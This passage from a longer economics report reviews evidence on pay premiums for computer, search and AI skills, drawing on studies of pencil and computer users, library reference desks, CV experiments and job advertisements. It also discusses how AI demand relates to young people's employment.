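*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) repeated the pencil paper's analysis ten years later, using a newer wave of the same German survey that covered more than 30,000 employees in 1998 and 1999. By then, 57% of them used a computer at work. Pencil users still earned nearly 6% more in the raw data, but the difference was not distinguishable from zero after controlling for personal characteristics and job tasks. The computer premium was about 12% with the same controls and about 8% with many more, including 77 occupation groups.

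Spitz-Oener's explanation, which the paper calls speculative, is that computer users and pencil users had become less alike in the jobs they did. In 1979 both groups mostly did the same kinds of jobs, such as office worker, technician and sales clerk. By the late 1990s the typical computer user was still an office worker, but pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses. Occupations that took up computers had also moved towards analysis and dealing with people, and employers paid more for that work.

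This answers the strongest version of the objection to the computer premium, because pencil users no longer earn a similar premium. It doesn't prove that the remaining 8% is a reward for computer skill. The full set of controls had already removed more than 70% of the raw pay gap. Computer use may also have replaced pencil use as the mark of a well-paid office worker, in which case the computer premium would still partly reflect the selection of better-paid workers into computer use.

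Spitz-Oener also found that people who used computers gained about 8% in pay from them, while the average worker would have gained about 6%, because computers had gone to the workers who stood to benefit most. So even a correct estimate of users' gains can be too high for someone who doesn't yet use the tool.

### Testing skills instead of counting users

All these studies recorded whether people used a computer, but not how well they used it. A secretary who knew word processing but worked in an office with typewriters counted as a non-user. *Returns to ICT Skills* (Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold, 2020) instead used the results of a test of information and communication technology (ICT) skills, taken by 53,879 workers in 19 countries. The test was part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, a survey that ran mostly in 2011 and 2012. It came close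 to measuring tool fluency, because people had to solve practical problems with web pages, e-mail, word processors and spreadsheets. In one problem, they had to handle requests for a meeting room on a booking website and e-mail a refusal to anyone they couldn't fit in.

People who do well on such a test also tend to read and calculate well, so comparing their pay with other people's again has a selection problem. To get around this, Falck and colleagues used differences in computer skills that came from the old telephone network and had nothing to do with ability. Early broadband ran over copper lines that telephone companies had laid decades before. West Germany's network was planned in the 1960s for telephone calls, which sounded equally good at any distance from the exchange. Broadband, however, stopped working beyond about 4.2 kilometres, so people in places just too far away had less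 chance to practise using computers.

Economists call such a source of accidental variation an instrument. Suppose people in places without early broadband score 0.2 standard deviations lower on the test and earn 5% less. If the missing broadband affected their pay only through their skills, then one standard deviation of skill raises pay by 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%. For comparisons across countries, the instrument was the number of telephone lines per person in 1996, which affected how early broadband arrived. Early broadband made the most difference to people who were 35 to 44 when they took the test, who had been starting work or university when broadband appeared.

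By this method, one standard deviation of ICT skill (41 points on the test) raised wages by about 24%. That is about three times the gap between the average American worker, who scored 285, and the average Japanese worker, who scored 299, the highest average in the sample. Closing that 14-point gap would raise pay by about 8%, roughly as much as an extra year of schooling. Around two-thirds of the gain came from people moving into occupations with more analysis and problem solving. The skill seems to have raised pay mainly by getting people into better jobs, which fits Krueger's worry about controlling for occupation.

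The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The estimate is about twice what a simple comparison of high and low scorers gives, although selection would normally make the simple comparison too high. Falck and colleagues attribute the gap partly to errors in the test scores and partly to the people whose skills broadband changed, who probably gained more than most because internet skills were scarce. The result also rests on limited variation, despite the number of workers. Only 13 of the 204 German municipalities lay beyond the distance limit, and the international result narrowly missed statistical significance under one way of calculating the margin of error. Broadband may have raised pay in other ways too, though the estimate held up when the researchers controlled for its direct effects on productivity.

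The result is even weaker for beginners. Early broadband improved the skills of people aged 20 to 34 less than half as much as those of people aged 35 to 44. Falck and colleagues also mention a randomised trial in which the economists Robert Fairlie and Peter Bahr gave computers to some community-college students from disadvantaged backgrounds in 2006 and followed them for seven years. The computers had no effect on the students' earnings. This is the cleanest test of whether computer skills raise pay for people at the start of their careers, although owning a computer is not the same as being skilled with one.

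### When office advertisements began to ask for software

Employers can also reward a tool skill by hiring only people who have it. Dillender and Forsythe (2022) studied this in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, using the American advertisements for office support jobs already described, in which employers asked for higher skills as they began to ask for new software. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), the researchers sorted the software mentioned in 8 million advertisements into 69 types, so that Microsoft Excel and Corel Quattro Pro both counted as spreadsheets.

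Firms were already asking for more education in the years before they added software to a job advertisement, and they raised the requirement substantially in the year they added it and the next two. The software was therefore probably part of a wider change in the job, not its only cause. Firms also kept the old duties, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Employers ask more from office and administrative support workers*.

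Dillender and Forsythe compared local labour markets where office software had spread more and less widely. Where it had spread more, there were fewer office support jobs, and college graduates in those jobs earned more than 3% more. According to the NBER summary, the higher pay went to college-educated women in particular, and demand for office support workers without degrees fell. Some wages outside office support also fell.

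So the graduates in these jobs did gain, but the gain was not a premium for knowing how to use a spreadsheet. A school-leaver who took an evening course in Excel would have met one of the new requirements but still lacked the degree, so the software skill was no longer enough to qualify.

Not every office program has worked this way. *New Technologies and the Labor Market* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2018) examined newspaper job advertisements from 1960 to 2000. Most new office technologies went with more analytical work, and in the paper's model their spread raised the pay advantage of college graduates. The Microsoft Office suite had the opposite effects. The two studies cover different decades and use different methods, so they don't necessarily conflict. A program that makes office work easier may open jobs to people without degrees for a while, until employers redesign the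 jobs around it.

### How a tool skill loses its value

Krueger expected the pay premium for using a computer to fall, because in 1989 more than half of American students were already learning to use computers at school and employers' demand seemed unlikely to keep growing as fast as before. By 1993 nearly half of workers used a computer keyboard at work, according to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* But in Germany the raw pay gap between users and non-users grew until the early 1990s and had hardly shrunk by 1999, so general computer use was still associated with better-paid jobs long after it had become common.

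Skill with a particular program is less likely to keep its value. The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' skill requirements change, and found the fastest change in technology-heavy occupations. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start out earning much more than other graduates, but this advantage shrinks by about half in their first decade of work. As they gain experience, many leave the fastest-changing occupations.

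Suppose knowing the current tools adds 20% to a graduate's starting pay, and a fifth of the remaining advantage disappears each year as employers switch to newer tools. About 10% is left after three years and about 2% after ten. Other experience adds to pay in the meantime, so the graduate's pay needn't fall. But a graduate who had relied on the tools alone would lose nearly all of the advantage before the age of 35.

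Where tools change quickly, a 23-year-old who has just learned the newest one has an advantage in getting a first job, because no competitor has used it for ten years. A few years later, that advantage passes to the next group of graduates.

Demand for a tool skill can fall quickly. Adobe Flash was a popular program for making web animations and games, but demand for Flash work collapsed after April 2010, when Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, published a letter explaining why iPhones and iPads would not run it. John Horton and Prasanna Tambe studied Flash specialists on an online freelance marketplace and found that their hourly pay did not fall. Many specialists, especially younger ones and those with other skills, moved to different work, and newcomers stopped learning Flash. Pay can stay the same when the number of workers falls along with the number of jobs.

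A premium for a tool skill may therefore hold steady only because other people have stopped learning it, so a steady premium doesn't show that the skill is still worth learning.

### Pay gaps between AI users and non-users

People who use AI at work also tend to earn more than people who don't. The first check on any such gap is whether the users already earned more before they had the tool. Accounting for earlier pay removed roughly nine-tenths of the computer premium in France and the whole gap in the Danish study of workplace chatbots.

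Comparing people in the same occupation removes only some of the differences between those who use generative AI and those who don't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that fewer than half of workers in most occupations use it. Many users and non-users therefore do very similar work, but something still leads only some of them to use AI. If it is curiosity, or a manager who encourages people to try things, it would probably have raised the users' pay even without AI.

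The effect of a skill on pay is hardest to measure for new graduates, because they have no earlier pay to compare. Researchers can hold grades and test scores constant, as Krueger did, and hope that these capture what employers notice. Or they can assign the skill themselves, by sending employers CVs that are identical except for a line about AI.

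## Search engines and the skill of finding information

The studies of the computer premium mostly treated computer use as one skill. Searching for information is a narrower skill. Before the mid-1990s, most people who needed a computer search had to ask a specialist to run it. Within about ten years, nearly everyone with an internet connection was doing their own searches.

### Asking a specialist to search

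Libraries began buying access to computer databases of articles in the late 1960s, and for about two decades trained staff did almost all the searching, according to Mischo and DeSart's *An End User Search Service with Customized Interface Software*. Dialog, a commercial service, sold access to many of these databases. The US National Library of Medicine ran Medline, an index of medical research. Both mostly held references and summaries, so a search produced a list of articles that somebody still had to find and read.

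Suppose an engineer at a shipyard wanted everything published on corrosion in ships' hulls. A librarian would ask what the engineer already knew, choose a database and check which subject terms its indexers used. The librarian would then type commands to find, say, 9,000 records on corrosion and 1,200 on hulls, and ask for the 80 that were in both sets. Dialog charged for connection time, so clumsy searching cost the library money, and librarians often planned their commands on paper first.

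During the 1970s and 1980s, employers increasingly wanted librarians who could search online databases. Zhou, in *Analysis of Trends in Demand for Computer-Related Skills for Academic Librarians*, examined 2,500 American job advertisements from five years between 1974 and 1994. None of the 15 advertisements in 1974 for librarians who worked directly with library users mentioned a computer skill. Online database searching appeared in about 37% of such advertisements in 1979 and about 75% in 1989. By 1994 its share had fallen to about 62%, while 24% asked for internet searching, which Zhou had not needed to count in earlier years.

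By then, people outside libraries had begun to run their own database searches. Sullivan, Borgman and Wippern (1990), in *End-users, mediated searches, and front-end assistance programs on Dialog*, trained 40 doctoral students to use Dialog and had each search for references on their own research topic. Skilled librarians ran the searches for another 20 students. The students who did their own searches found as many relevant references as the librarians did, with fewer irrelevant ones, and were just as satisfied as the students who had librarians search for them.

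The students had an advantage because they knew their subjects, while the librarians had to learn from them what to look for. They were also doctoral students with training, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have used Dialog. But it does suggest that much of the specialist's skill was in operating an awkward system, and that someone who knew the subject well could learn to do this. Web search engines later removed most of the awkwardness. By the mid-2000s, 84% of American internet users had used a search engine, and the average internet user ran 33 searches a month, according to Pew Research Center.

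### Fewer questions at the reference desk

Since before the web was in common use, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), whose members are mostly large university libraries in North America, has counted the questions people ask library staff. The table shows the figures for the median library.

| Year | Reference questions | Library staff | Students at the university | Attendance at library classes |
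|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 125,103 | 271 | 18,290 | 7,137 |
| 1996 | 155,336 | 264 | 18,320 | 8,410 |
| 2000 | 115,636 | 267 | 18,908 | 9,596 |
| 2005 | 65,168 | 267 | 22,047 | 13,782 |
| 2009 | 55,416 | 249 | 23,303 | 14,958 |

The number of questions that libraries answered fell by 64% between 1996 and 2009, even though the number of students grew. The median library answered roughly 8.5 questions per student in 1996 and about 2.5 in 2009. The fall began before Google was founded in 1998, when people were already using earlier search engines such as AltaVista.

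Library employment fell much less than the number of questions libraries answered. In 2007 the median library had 266 staff, two more than in 1996, even though it answered 60% fewer questions. Most of the later drop in staff came in 2009, during a recession. By 2011 questions were down 65% from 1991 and staff were down 10%, according to ARL's *Research Library Trends* (2012).

Answering questions was only part of librarians' work, and they moved into other tasks. Attendance at their classes more than doubled between 1991 and 2009, as the table shows. Information Today, whose magazines covered the online search business for almost 50 years, describes the same change in universities, where librarians went from doing searches for people to teaching them to search. A simple count also gives every question equal weight, and ARL notes that the people who still came to the desk often needed more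 help than before. For example, people could now look up the population of Peru online, but a student with a half-formed thesis topic still wanted to talk to a librarian.

Federal data covering American academic libraries of all sizes show no collapse in the number of librarians. Godbey and Hoffman, in *Characteristics of United States Academic Libraries in 2020 and Regional Changes*, found that the average number per institution grew slowly until 2008, dipped in 2010 and then followed different trends in different regions. The data source changed in 2012, so levels before and after that year are not strictly comparable. But the number of students per librarian rose between 1996 and 2016.

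None of these counts separates newly qualified librarians from experienced ones, so they can't show whether libraries hired fewer beginners.

Academic reference desks are still in use. *The State of U.S. Academic Libraries* (Goek, 2026) reports that the median American academic library handled 1,132 questions and consultations in the 2023–24 academic year, or about 22 a week. That figure covers small colleges as well as research universities, so it can't extend the older series.

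### Travel agents

Travel agents also looked things up for other people, and their job is easier for a beginner to get than a librarian's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* lists a high school diploma as the typical qualification, with no previous experience and some training on the job. The United States had about 74,100 travel agents in 2014, and the bureau expected that number to fall 12% by 2024 because people could research and book trips online, according to Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*. In 2025 there were 61,500, 17% fewer than in 2014, and the bureau now expects almost no change over the following ten years.

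The pandemic may account for some of the extra loss. Travel agents also faced threats other than search. US airlines had begun cutting agents' commissions in the mid-1990s, and customers could buy tickets online as well as look them up. Even so, travel agents differed from librarians much as typists differed from secretaries, because finding and booking trips was most of a travel agent's job, while answering questions was one of a librarian's many duties.

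### An experiment with and without the web

In *A day without a search engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013) measured how much time a search engine saves. They took queries that people in the United States typed into a major search engine on one day in May 2009. They discarded queries that only made sense online, such as a search for a particular website, and had graduate students in information science turn the rest into questions. This left 305 questions that both a library and the web might answer.

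Chen and colleagues recruited 244 people at the University of Michigan for the first part of the experiment, which they describe in a 2010 working paper. Half were searchers, and each of the others watched one searcher and logged what that person did and how long it took. Each searcher got five questions. One group could use anything on the web. The other group worked in the university's main library with its catalogue and printed material, and could ask a reference librarian for help with two of the five questions. Searchers earned up to $4 a question, half for giving an answer and half for its quality.

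The final version adds questions from the Internet Public Library, a free website where librarians answered the public's questions. The table gives the results for both sets of questions. The times cover only questions that both groups answered.

| | On the web | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 87% to 90% |
| Average time, search-engine questions | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
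| Average time, Internet Public Library questions | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Factual answers that were correct | 66% | 43% |

Someone who looked up three things a day in a library would spend a little over an hour on them. On the web, they could look up nine in the same time. A firm could therefore save the time or ask its staff to look up far more, and office workers' reliance on search suggests that many firms asked for more lookups.

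The comparison probably overstates the web's advantage a little. The first set of questions came from people who had chosen to use a search engine, presumably because they expected it to work. With the questions from the Internet Public Library, the web's lead in time was smaller, and raters judged the library's sources better overall. The participants were also used to searching online, and an experienced library user of the 1980s might have taken less than their 22 minutes.

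Searchers found an answer on the web every time, but about a third of the factual answers were wrong. Raters also judged the web sources more relevant to the questions but less trustworthy than the library sources. Search engines made answers easy to find, so judging whether an answer was right became the harder part of the skill.

### How search skill differs between people

In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai (2002) measured how well people search by giving search tasks to a random sample of internet users from one suburban US county and recording whether they succeeded and how long they took. Success and speed both varied widely. Younger people and those with more experience online did better, while men and women differed little.

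Hargittai (2010), in *Digital Na(t)ives*, found that online abilities still differed within a diverse group of young adults who had grown up with the internet, even among those with similar access to it and similar experience of it. Familiarity evidently doesn't make everybody good at searching, since a person can search every day for years, take the first result each time, and never learn that a different query would have found a better one.

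The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run much larger tests. Its first survey of adults included the ICT test that Falck and colleagues used. In the 2023 survey, the OECD replaced that test with one of "adaptive problem solving". According to *Adult problem solving skills*, people now have to choose among physical, social and digital resources, change their approach when circumstances change, and keep track of their own progress. In some problems, asking a colleague might be better than searching the web.

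The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024) reports average scores of 252 in Singapore, 247 in the United States, 226 in Poland and 218 in Chile. The share of adults who use the internet rose from 76% in 2012 to 93% in 2023. The new test is closer to what an employer would want from a junior analyst, but it measures search skill less well than the test it replaced.

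The change also makes it hard to tell whether young adults have become better at solving problems with digital tools. The OECD reports changes since the first survey for literacy and numeracy but not for problem solving. Classick, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)*, compared people aged 16 to 24 in England in 2012 and 2023 and looked for reasons the later group's skills had improved. Better reading should help with searching, since much of searching is deciding which page to believe, but that is an indirect argument and doesn't show how well those young people use a search engine.

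### Why employers stop paying for a common skill

The librarians' advertisements show that search skill once helped people get hired, but not what it was worth in pay. The estimate by Falck and colleagues doesn't isolate that value either, because their test also covered other computer skills.

Employers can stop paying extra for a skill once most applicants have it, even if it is just as useful to them as before. Suppose an analyst who can search the web is worth $3,000 a year more to a firm than one who can't. If only ten of 100 applicants can do so, firms will compete for those ten and may offer them most of the $3,000. If 95 can, an applicant who asks for the extra money will lose the job to one of the other 94, and the firm will keep the full $3,000.

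Employers also stop mentioning the skill in advertisements, either because they no longer need it or because they assume applicants have it. Zhou attributes the falling demand for online database searching in 1994 to libraries relying less on the old services, which is probably right for a skill tied to Dialog. When an advertisement for an office job doesn't mention web search, the employer more likely takes the skill for granted.

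Hargittai found large differences in skill between people who could all use the web, so in principle employers could still reward the best searchers, but recognising them is difficult. If 30 of 100 applicants search well and all 100 put "internet research" on their CVs, the employer learns nothing from the phrase, because each applicant still has a 30% chance of being a good searcher. If 24 of the good searchers and only six of the others wrote it, an applicant who did would have an 80% chance. But adding the phrase takes no effort, so mediocre searchers have no reason to leave it out.

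Employers could test applicants' search skills, as most of the temporary employment agencies in Krueger's study did for computer skills. For most jobs, though, the gain from hiring a somewhat better searcher probably doesn't justify the effort. Good searchers may still benefit later, when a manager notices that they produce accurate figures sooner. But the reward would look like a promotion for good work, and researchers studying pay would have no way to attribute it to search skill.

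Search engines also left beginners plenty of work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the web group typically typed about three queries for each question, opened 3.9 links and used 1.6 sources in the answer. The searcher still had to read the pages, decide which to trust and write a reply. A manager who wanted to know about shop rents in Poland could find the sources in minutes, but someone, often the junior analyst, had to read them and combine the information. An AI assistant also reads the sources and drafts the answer.

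## Whether employers reward AI skills in applicants

In the 1980s, knowing how to search a database helped librarians get hired, but twenty years later employers assumed that any office worker could search the web. Skill with AI assistants is probably somewhere between an advantage in hiring and a basic expectation. Employer surveys, job advertisements and interview invitations give quite different impressions of how much it helps a beginner.

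### What employers say they want

AI has changed what about two in three employers want from entry-level hires, according to Marken and Malek Ash's *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (2026), an article for Gallup. Turner's *Job hunting?* (2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, says that employers expect recruits to use AI but care more about critical thinking, because they think people who reason well will keep up as the technology changes.

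For its *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026), the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asked American companies that recruit graduates to rate eight skills from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Communication, teamwork and critical thinking scored about 4.5. AI skills came last with 2.8, a little below "somewhat important". Researchers at the Strada Institute surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters for *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, and AI literacy also came last among the skills sought in new graduates, according to the business website Rework.

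Recruiters of business-school graduates seem keener on AI skills. GMAC's *In the Age of AI, Employers Say Human Skills Matter More* (2026), a survey of more than 600 recruiters in 39 countries, found that technology, AI and data skills had gained the most importance over a year, but that recruiters still put communication, problem-solving and adaptability first. Many of these graduates have worked for several years, so the survey is only a rough guide to first jobs.

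Rankings like these are weak evidence about hiring, because few employers would say in a survey that critical thinking doesn't matter. A low rank also doesn't mean applicants can do without the skill. An employer that can teach its AI tools in a week but can't teach good judgement has reason to rank judgement higher, even if every recruit will use AI daily. In NACE's survey, 58% of employers gave interns projects that involved AI, so many seem willing to teach some AI skills themselves.

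### What advertisements ask for

NACE also asked employers how many of their jobs require AI skills and how many job descriptions mention them. The autumn figures come from NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025).

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that require AI skills | 13.3% | 35% |
| Entry-level job descriptions that mention AI skills | 10.5% | 16.5% |

NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* bases its headline on the figures in the top row. That comparison is doubtful because the autumn figure seems to cover all the employers' jobs and the spring figure only entry-level ones. The figures in the bottom row are comparable, and they show a rise of somewhat more than half.

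The sample is also small and unusual. The spring survey had 185 employers, nearly a quarter of them with more than 20,000 employees, and only about one in five eligible NACE members replied. The autumn survey covered only members, while the spring survey added 43 other companies.

If we take the spring figures at face value, more than half of the entry-level jobs that require AI skills don't mention them in the description. Employers may already take the skills for granted, as they do web search. But only 28% said they were looking for candidates with AI skills, 43% said they weren't, and the rest were unsure. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a third of jobs requiring the skills. Some employers probably said a job "requires" AI skills when they meant the recruit would end up using AI.

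NACE asked the employers who wanted AI skills which ones they wanted, and 44 answered. More than half chose each of the four options: picking a suitable tool, writing good prompts, checking and revising the output, and developing AI tools to raise productivity. Most of these skills fit the definition of tool fluency, and none requires a computer science degree.

Counts of all job advertisements give far lower figures. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses Lightcast's data, found that under 2% of American advertisements asked for an AI skill in 2024. That count is older and includes jobs for lorry drivers and nurses, whereas NACE's employers mostly recruit graduates for office jobs. NACE's 16.5% is therefore more relevant to a beginner looking for an analyst's job, and the AI Index's figure to one looking for any job.

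### Testing AI use in interviews

Employers can learn more about applicants' AI skills by watching them use AI than by reading their claims. The design-software company Canva announced in June 2025 that it expected applicants for engineering jobs to use AI assistants in technical interviews. The assistants could solve its old coding questions, so the company switched to vaguer and more realistic problems. Later that year, Meta began testing coding interviews in which applicants could use an AI assistant. In early 2026, newspapers reported that the consultancy McKinsey was asking some graduate applicants to work on a case with Lilli, its in-house AI assistant, and judging how they questioned it and interpreted its answers.

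The McKinsey exercise is close to the daily work of the junior analyst at the market-research firm. To do well, an applicant has to notice the assistant's mistakes, which takes some knowledge of business as well as of the tool. These interviews may therefore reward underlying business skill more than familiarity with AI. They are also expensive to design, but these firms get enough applicants to make it worthwhile. Smaller employers may not use them, just as they rarely tested applicants' web searching.

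### Recruiters choosing between invented CVs

The most favourable evidence for AI skills comes from an experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026). In August and September 2025, the researchers used an online survey platform to recruit 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Each person saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose which candidate in each pair to invite to interview. Some CVs mentioned no AI skills, while others listed them either without proof or with a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university.

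Recruiters with no preference between two otherwise equal CVs would have picked each one half the time. AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers gained most, reaching about 72% with a LinkedIn certificate. Office assistants reached 55% to 60%. Graphic designers who listed AI skills without proof gained almost nothing, and 44% of recruiters for design jobs wrote negatively about such skills, compared with a quarter or fewer of recruiters for the other jobs.

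AI skills also helped candidates at a disadvantage. When recruiters compared a 60-year-old office assistant with a 32-year-old, they invited the older candidate to interview about 35% of the time if that candidate had no AI skills, and about half the time if the candidate had an AI certificate from a company or university.

Certificates otherwise added little to a plain claim of AI skills. Stephany and colleagues single out office assistants without a degree as an exception, because a university certificate raised their chance of an invitation by up to 25 points. But claiming AI skills without proof produced most of that gain. They estimate that the certificate multiplied the odds of an invitation by about 2.8 and the unproven claim by about 2.5. An applicant with a 30% chance and no AI skills would rise to about 54% with the certificate and 52% with the claim alone, a difference well within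 the margin of error. Certificates from LinkedIn and technology companies did worse than the unproven claim.

The recruiters' own use of AI mattered more. Those who used it daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills only slightly more often than chance, whatever the job.

There are several reasons to doubt that a new graduate would see the same gains. The choices were hypothetical, and recruiters had to pick one of two nearly identical CVs, so even a slight preference could decide the matter. In the equal pairs, no CV had a different extra skill, such as a foreign language, so the experiment can't show whether AI skills in particular helped or any addition would have. The German pay study included a check of this sort by asking about pencils. Even the younger candidates had three to five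 years' experience. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work, and Microsoft sells AI assistants and owns LinkedIn, which sells the courses.

### Applications to real vacancies

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to real entry-level vacancies in Britain that asked for no more than a year's experience. They decided at random whether each CV included AI qualifications. Overall, the qualifications made no statistically significant difference to the number of replies.

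The researchers did find gains for applicants with AI qualifications in two of the six kinds of job they tested, marketing and engineering. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics reports in *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026) that 16% of marketing applications with AI qualifications led to an interview invitation, compared with 7% of those without. In engineering the figures were 10% and 4%, but that gap was statistically significant only when the researchers counted every positive reply, not just interview invitations.

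The blog warns against making much of this, because anyone who runs enough comparisons will find some effects by chance. With six kinds of job and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four even if AI qualifications never mattered. The chance of two would be about 3% if the tests were independent, so the result is hard to dismiss entirely. Still, neither gain would pass a stricter threshold that allowed for six tests.

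The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The qualifications were advanced ones in AI, which people then understood as a technical field rather than the use of chatbots. Firpo and colleagues also showed the CVs to more than 700 people with hiring experience, who noticed the AI qualifications and took them as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social ones. An employer looking for a sociable trainee might have seen no net advantage.

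A second British trial found the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024), graduates who had taken a university module on AI in business got more interview invitations than those who hadn't, and for better-paid jobs. The CVs belonged to four real economics students, two men and two women, and were sent to more than 1,300 private firms, according to IZA's *AI capital boosts employment prospects for economics graduates* (2024). With so few students, something else about those who had taken the module could have helped them. Invented CVs that differ in a single respect avoid this problem.

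| Experiment | When | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephany and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Invented, 3–5 years' experience for the young | Chosen 8 to 15 points more often |
| Firpo and colleagues | 2021 | Invented, applying for entry-level jobs | No overall effect, gains in marketing and engineering |
| Drydakis | Published March 2024 | Four real economics students | More invitations, for better-paid jobs |

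### Why the experiments disagree

Firpo and colleagues found no overall gain and Stephany and colleagues found a clear one, but the two results are closer than they look. An 8-point gain in the recruiters' choices means that they preferred the candidate with AI skills by 58 to 42, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. A 15-point gain means odds of about 1.9 to 1. Real employers reply to far fewer applicants, so the same improvement in odds adds fewer points. If 7% of ordinary CVs lead to an interview, as in the marketing applications, the rate would rise to between 9% and 12%, a gain of two to five points.

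With roughly 590 CVs in each group, the 2021 trial could reliably detect only gains of about four points or more. It could therefore have missed most of the effect that Stephany and colleagues found, even if employers had already had the same preference in 2021. A null result from the trial rules out a large benefit across all entry-level jobs, but not a modest one.

Timing probably matters too, because by autumn 2025 many recruiters used chatbots themselves and knew what an applicant meant by "prompt engineering". Stephany and colleagues found in their experiment that these recruiters were the ones who rewarded AI skills, and there were presumably few of them in 2021. Attention is another difference, since someone paid to compare two CVs on a screen will notice the line about AI, while a recruiter with 300 applications may stop reading at the degree.

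The evidence suggests that AI skills probably help applicants a little now, and more when the person reading the CV uses AI. The best test would repeat the 2021 trial with generative AI skills and several thousand applications. Drydakis's findings on students and the marketing result give some reason to expect business graduates to benefit.

### The advertised pay premium

British online job advertisements that ask for AI skills offer about 20% more pay than comparable ones, according to work by Matthew Bone and colleagues that Stephany and colleagues cite. The figure describes advertised jobs, so a worker who learns to use AI won't necessarily earn 20% more.

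Suppose a London bank pays its analysts £36,000 and mentions AI in every job advertisement, while a regional insurer pays £30,000 and never mentions it. The bank pays 20% more, but neither employer pays extra for AI skills. The bank would also pay £36,000 to an analyst with no AI experience, if it hired one. A comparison of advertisements can adjust for occupation and region, but hardly for everything else that makes some employers pay more.

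Applicants with AI skills may also be more motivated or have been to better universities, and Stephany and colleagues suggest that AI skills may indicate a general readiness to learn new things. The studies of office computers have the same selection problem. The jobs vary a great deal too. Employers ask for AI skills when hiring both engineers who build machine-learning systems and assistants who can use Copilot, but only the engineers have years of scarce training.

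The pay premium for AI skills is smaller when the jobs compared are more alike. Liudmila Alekseeva and colleagues studied American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found that those asking for AI skills offered 11% more than others at the same firm, and 5% more than others with the same job title. These were mostly specialist skills from before ChatGPT, so the figures don't apply directly to generative AI skills. But Krueger found the same pattern for computers, and a beginner can reasonably expect a premium nearer the bottom of the range.

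### Demand for AI jobs and young people's employment

Growing demand for AI skills may also hurt people who don't have them. The share of 18-to-24-year-olds in work fell by 2.24 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Rodgers and Kassens estimate in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) that demand for AI jobs accounts for about 45% of that fall and about a third of the rise in the group's unemployment rate. If the estimate is right, about one young person in 100, or very roughly 300,000 people, are without a job because of demand for AI jobs.

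The economists linked answers to the household survey with conditions in each state and month. They measured AI demand with Lightcast's job advertisements, counting those that asked for a skill from any of ten groups, including generative AI, machine learning and neural networks. The measure captures the skills that employers list, but not whether they use AI to do beginners' work, so the 45% shouldn't be read as the share of lost jobs that AI has replaced. Rodgers and Kassens suggest that demand for AI skills raises the requirements for first jobs and so shuts some young people out.

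They compared AI demand with four other factors, and the overall number of job openings mattered most. Their results for recent graduates, in percentage points, illustrate the calculation.

| Factor | Effect on share in work | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings overall | -2.64 | +2.20 |
| More AI-related openings | -0.79 | +1.68 |
| Shrinking manufacturing | +2.22 | -1.60 |
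| Foreign-born population and women's federal jobs | +0.15 | -0.10 |
| Sum of the factors | -1.06 | +2.18 |
| Actual change | -3.23 | +1.98 |

Some factors push in opposite directions, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. AI demand and the fall in openings would each explain most of the rise in graduates' unemployment, and together they would explain nearly twice the actual rise. The percentages also depend on what they are measured against. AI demand accounts for 24% of the actual fall in the share of graduates in work, but 75% of the fall the model predicts.

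Read causally, the manufacturing row would mean that the decline of factories put an extra two graduates in every 100 into work, which is hard to believe. More likely, manufacturing jobs happened to shrink at the same time as something else that helped graduates. The same could be true of AI advertisements, which grew while interest rates stayed high and technology firms were hiring less. They are also most common in states with many technology firms. The proposed mechanism is plausible for a graduate who wants to be an analyst, but less so for an 18-year-old looking for work in a shop, and the 45% figure includes both.

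The estimate adds to the evidence that something related to AI has made it harder to start a career, though Rodgers and Kassens think the general hiring slowdown did more. The estimate is a poor basis for saying exactly how much of the added difficulty is due to AI.

### Applications written with AI

Beginners also use AI to apply for jobs. Among American students graduating in 2025, 33% used it in their job search, about two-thirds of them for cover letters, according to NACE figures in Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026). A year later the share was 46%, according to NACE's *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026). Many of those who didn't use AI said they would rather do the work themselves.

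Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a good cover letter because it took effort to write. Suppose a graduate who knows the field can write a tailored letter in half an hour, while a weaker applicant needs three hours. If a better chance of an interview is worth about an hour's work to each of them, only the stronger applicant will write one, and the employer can tell from the letter who is stronger. Economists call such a letter a signal. With an AI assistant, both applicants can write one in two minutes, so both send one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

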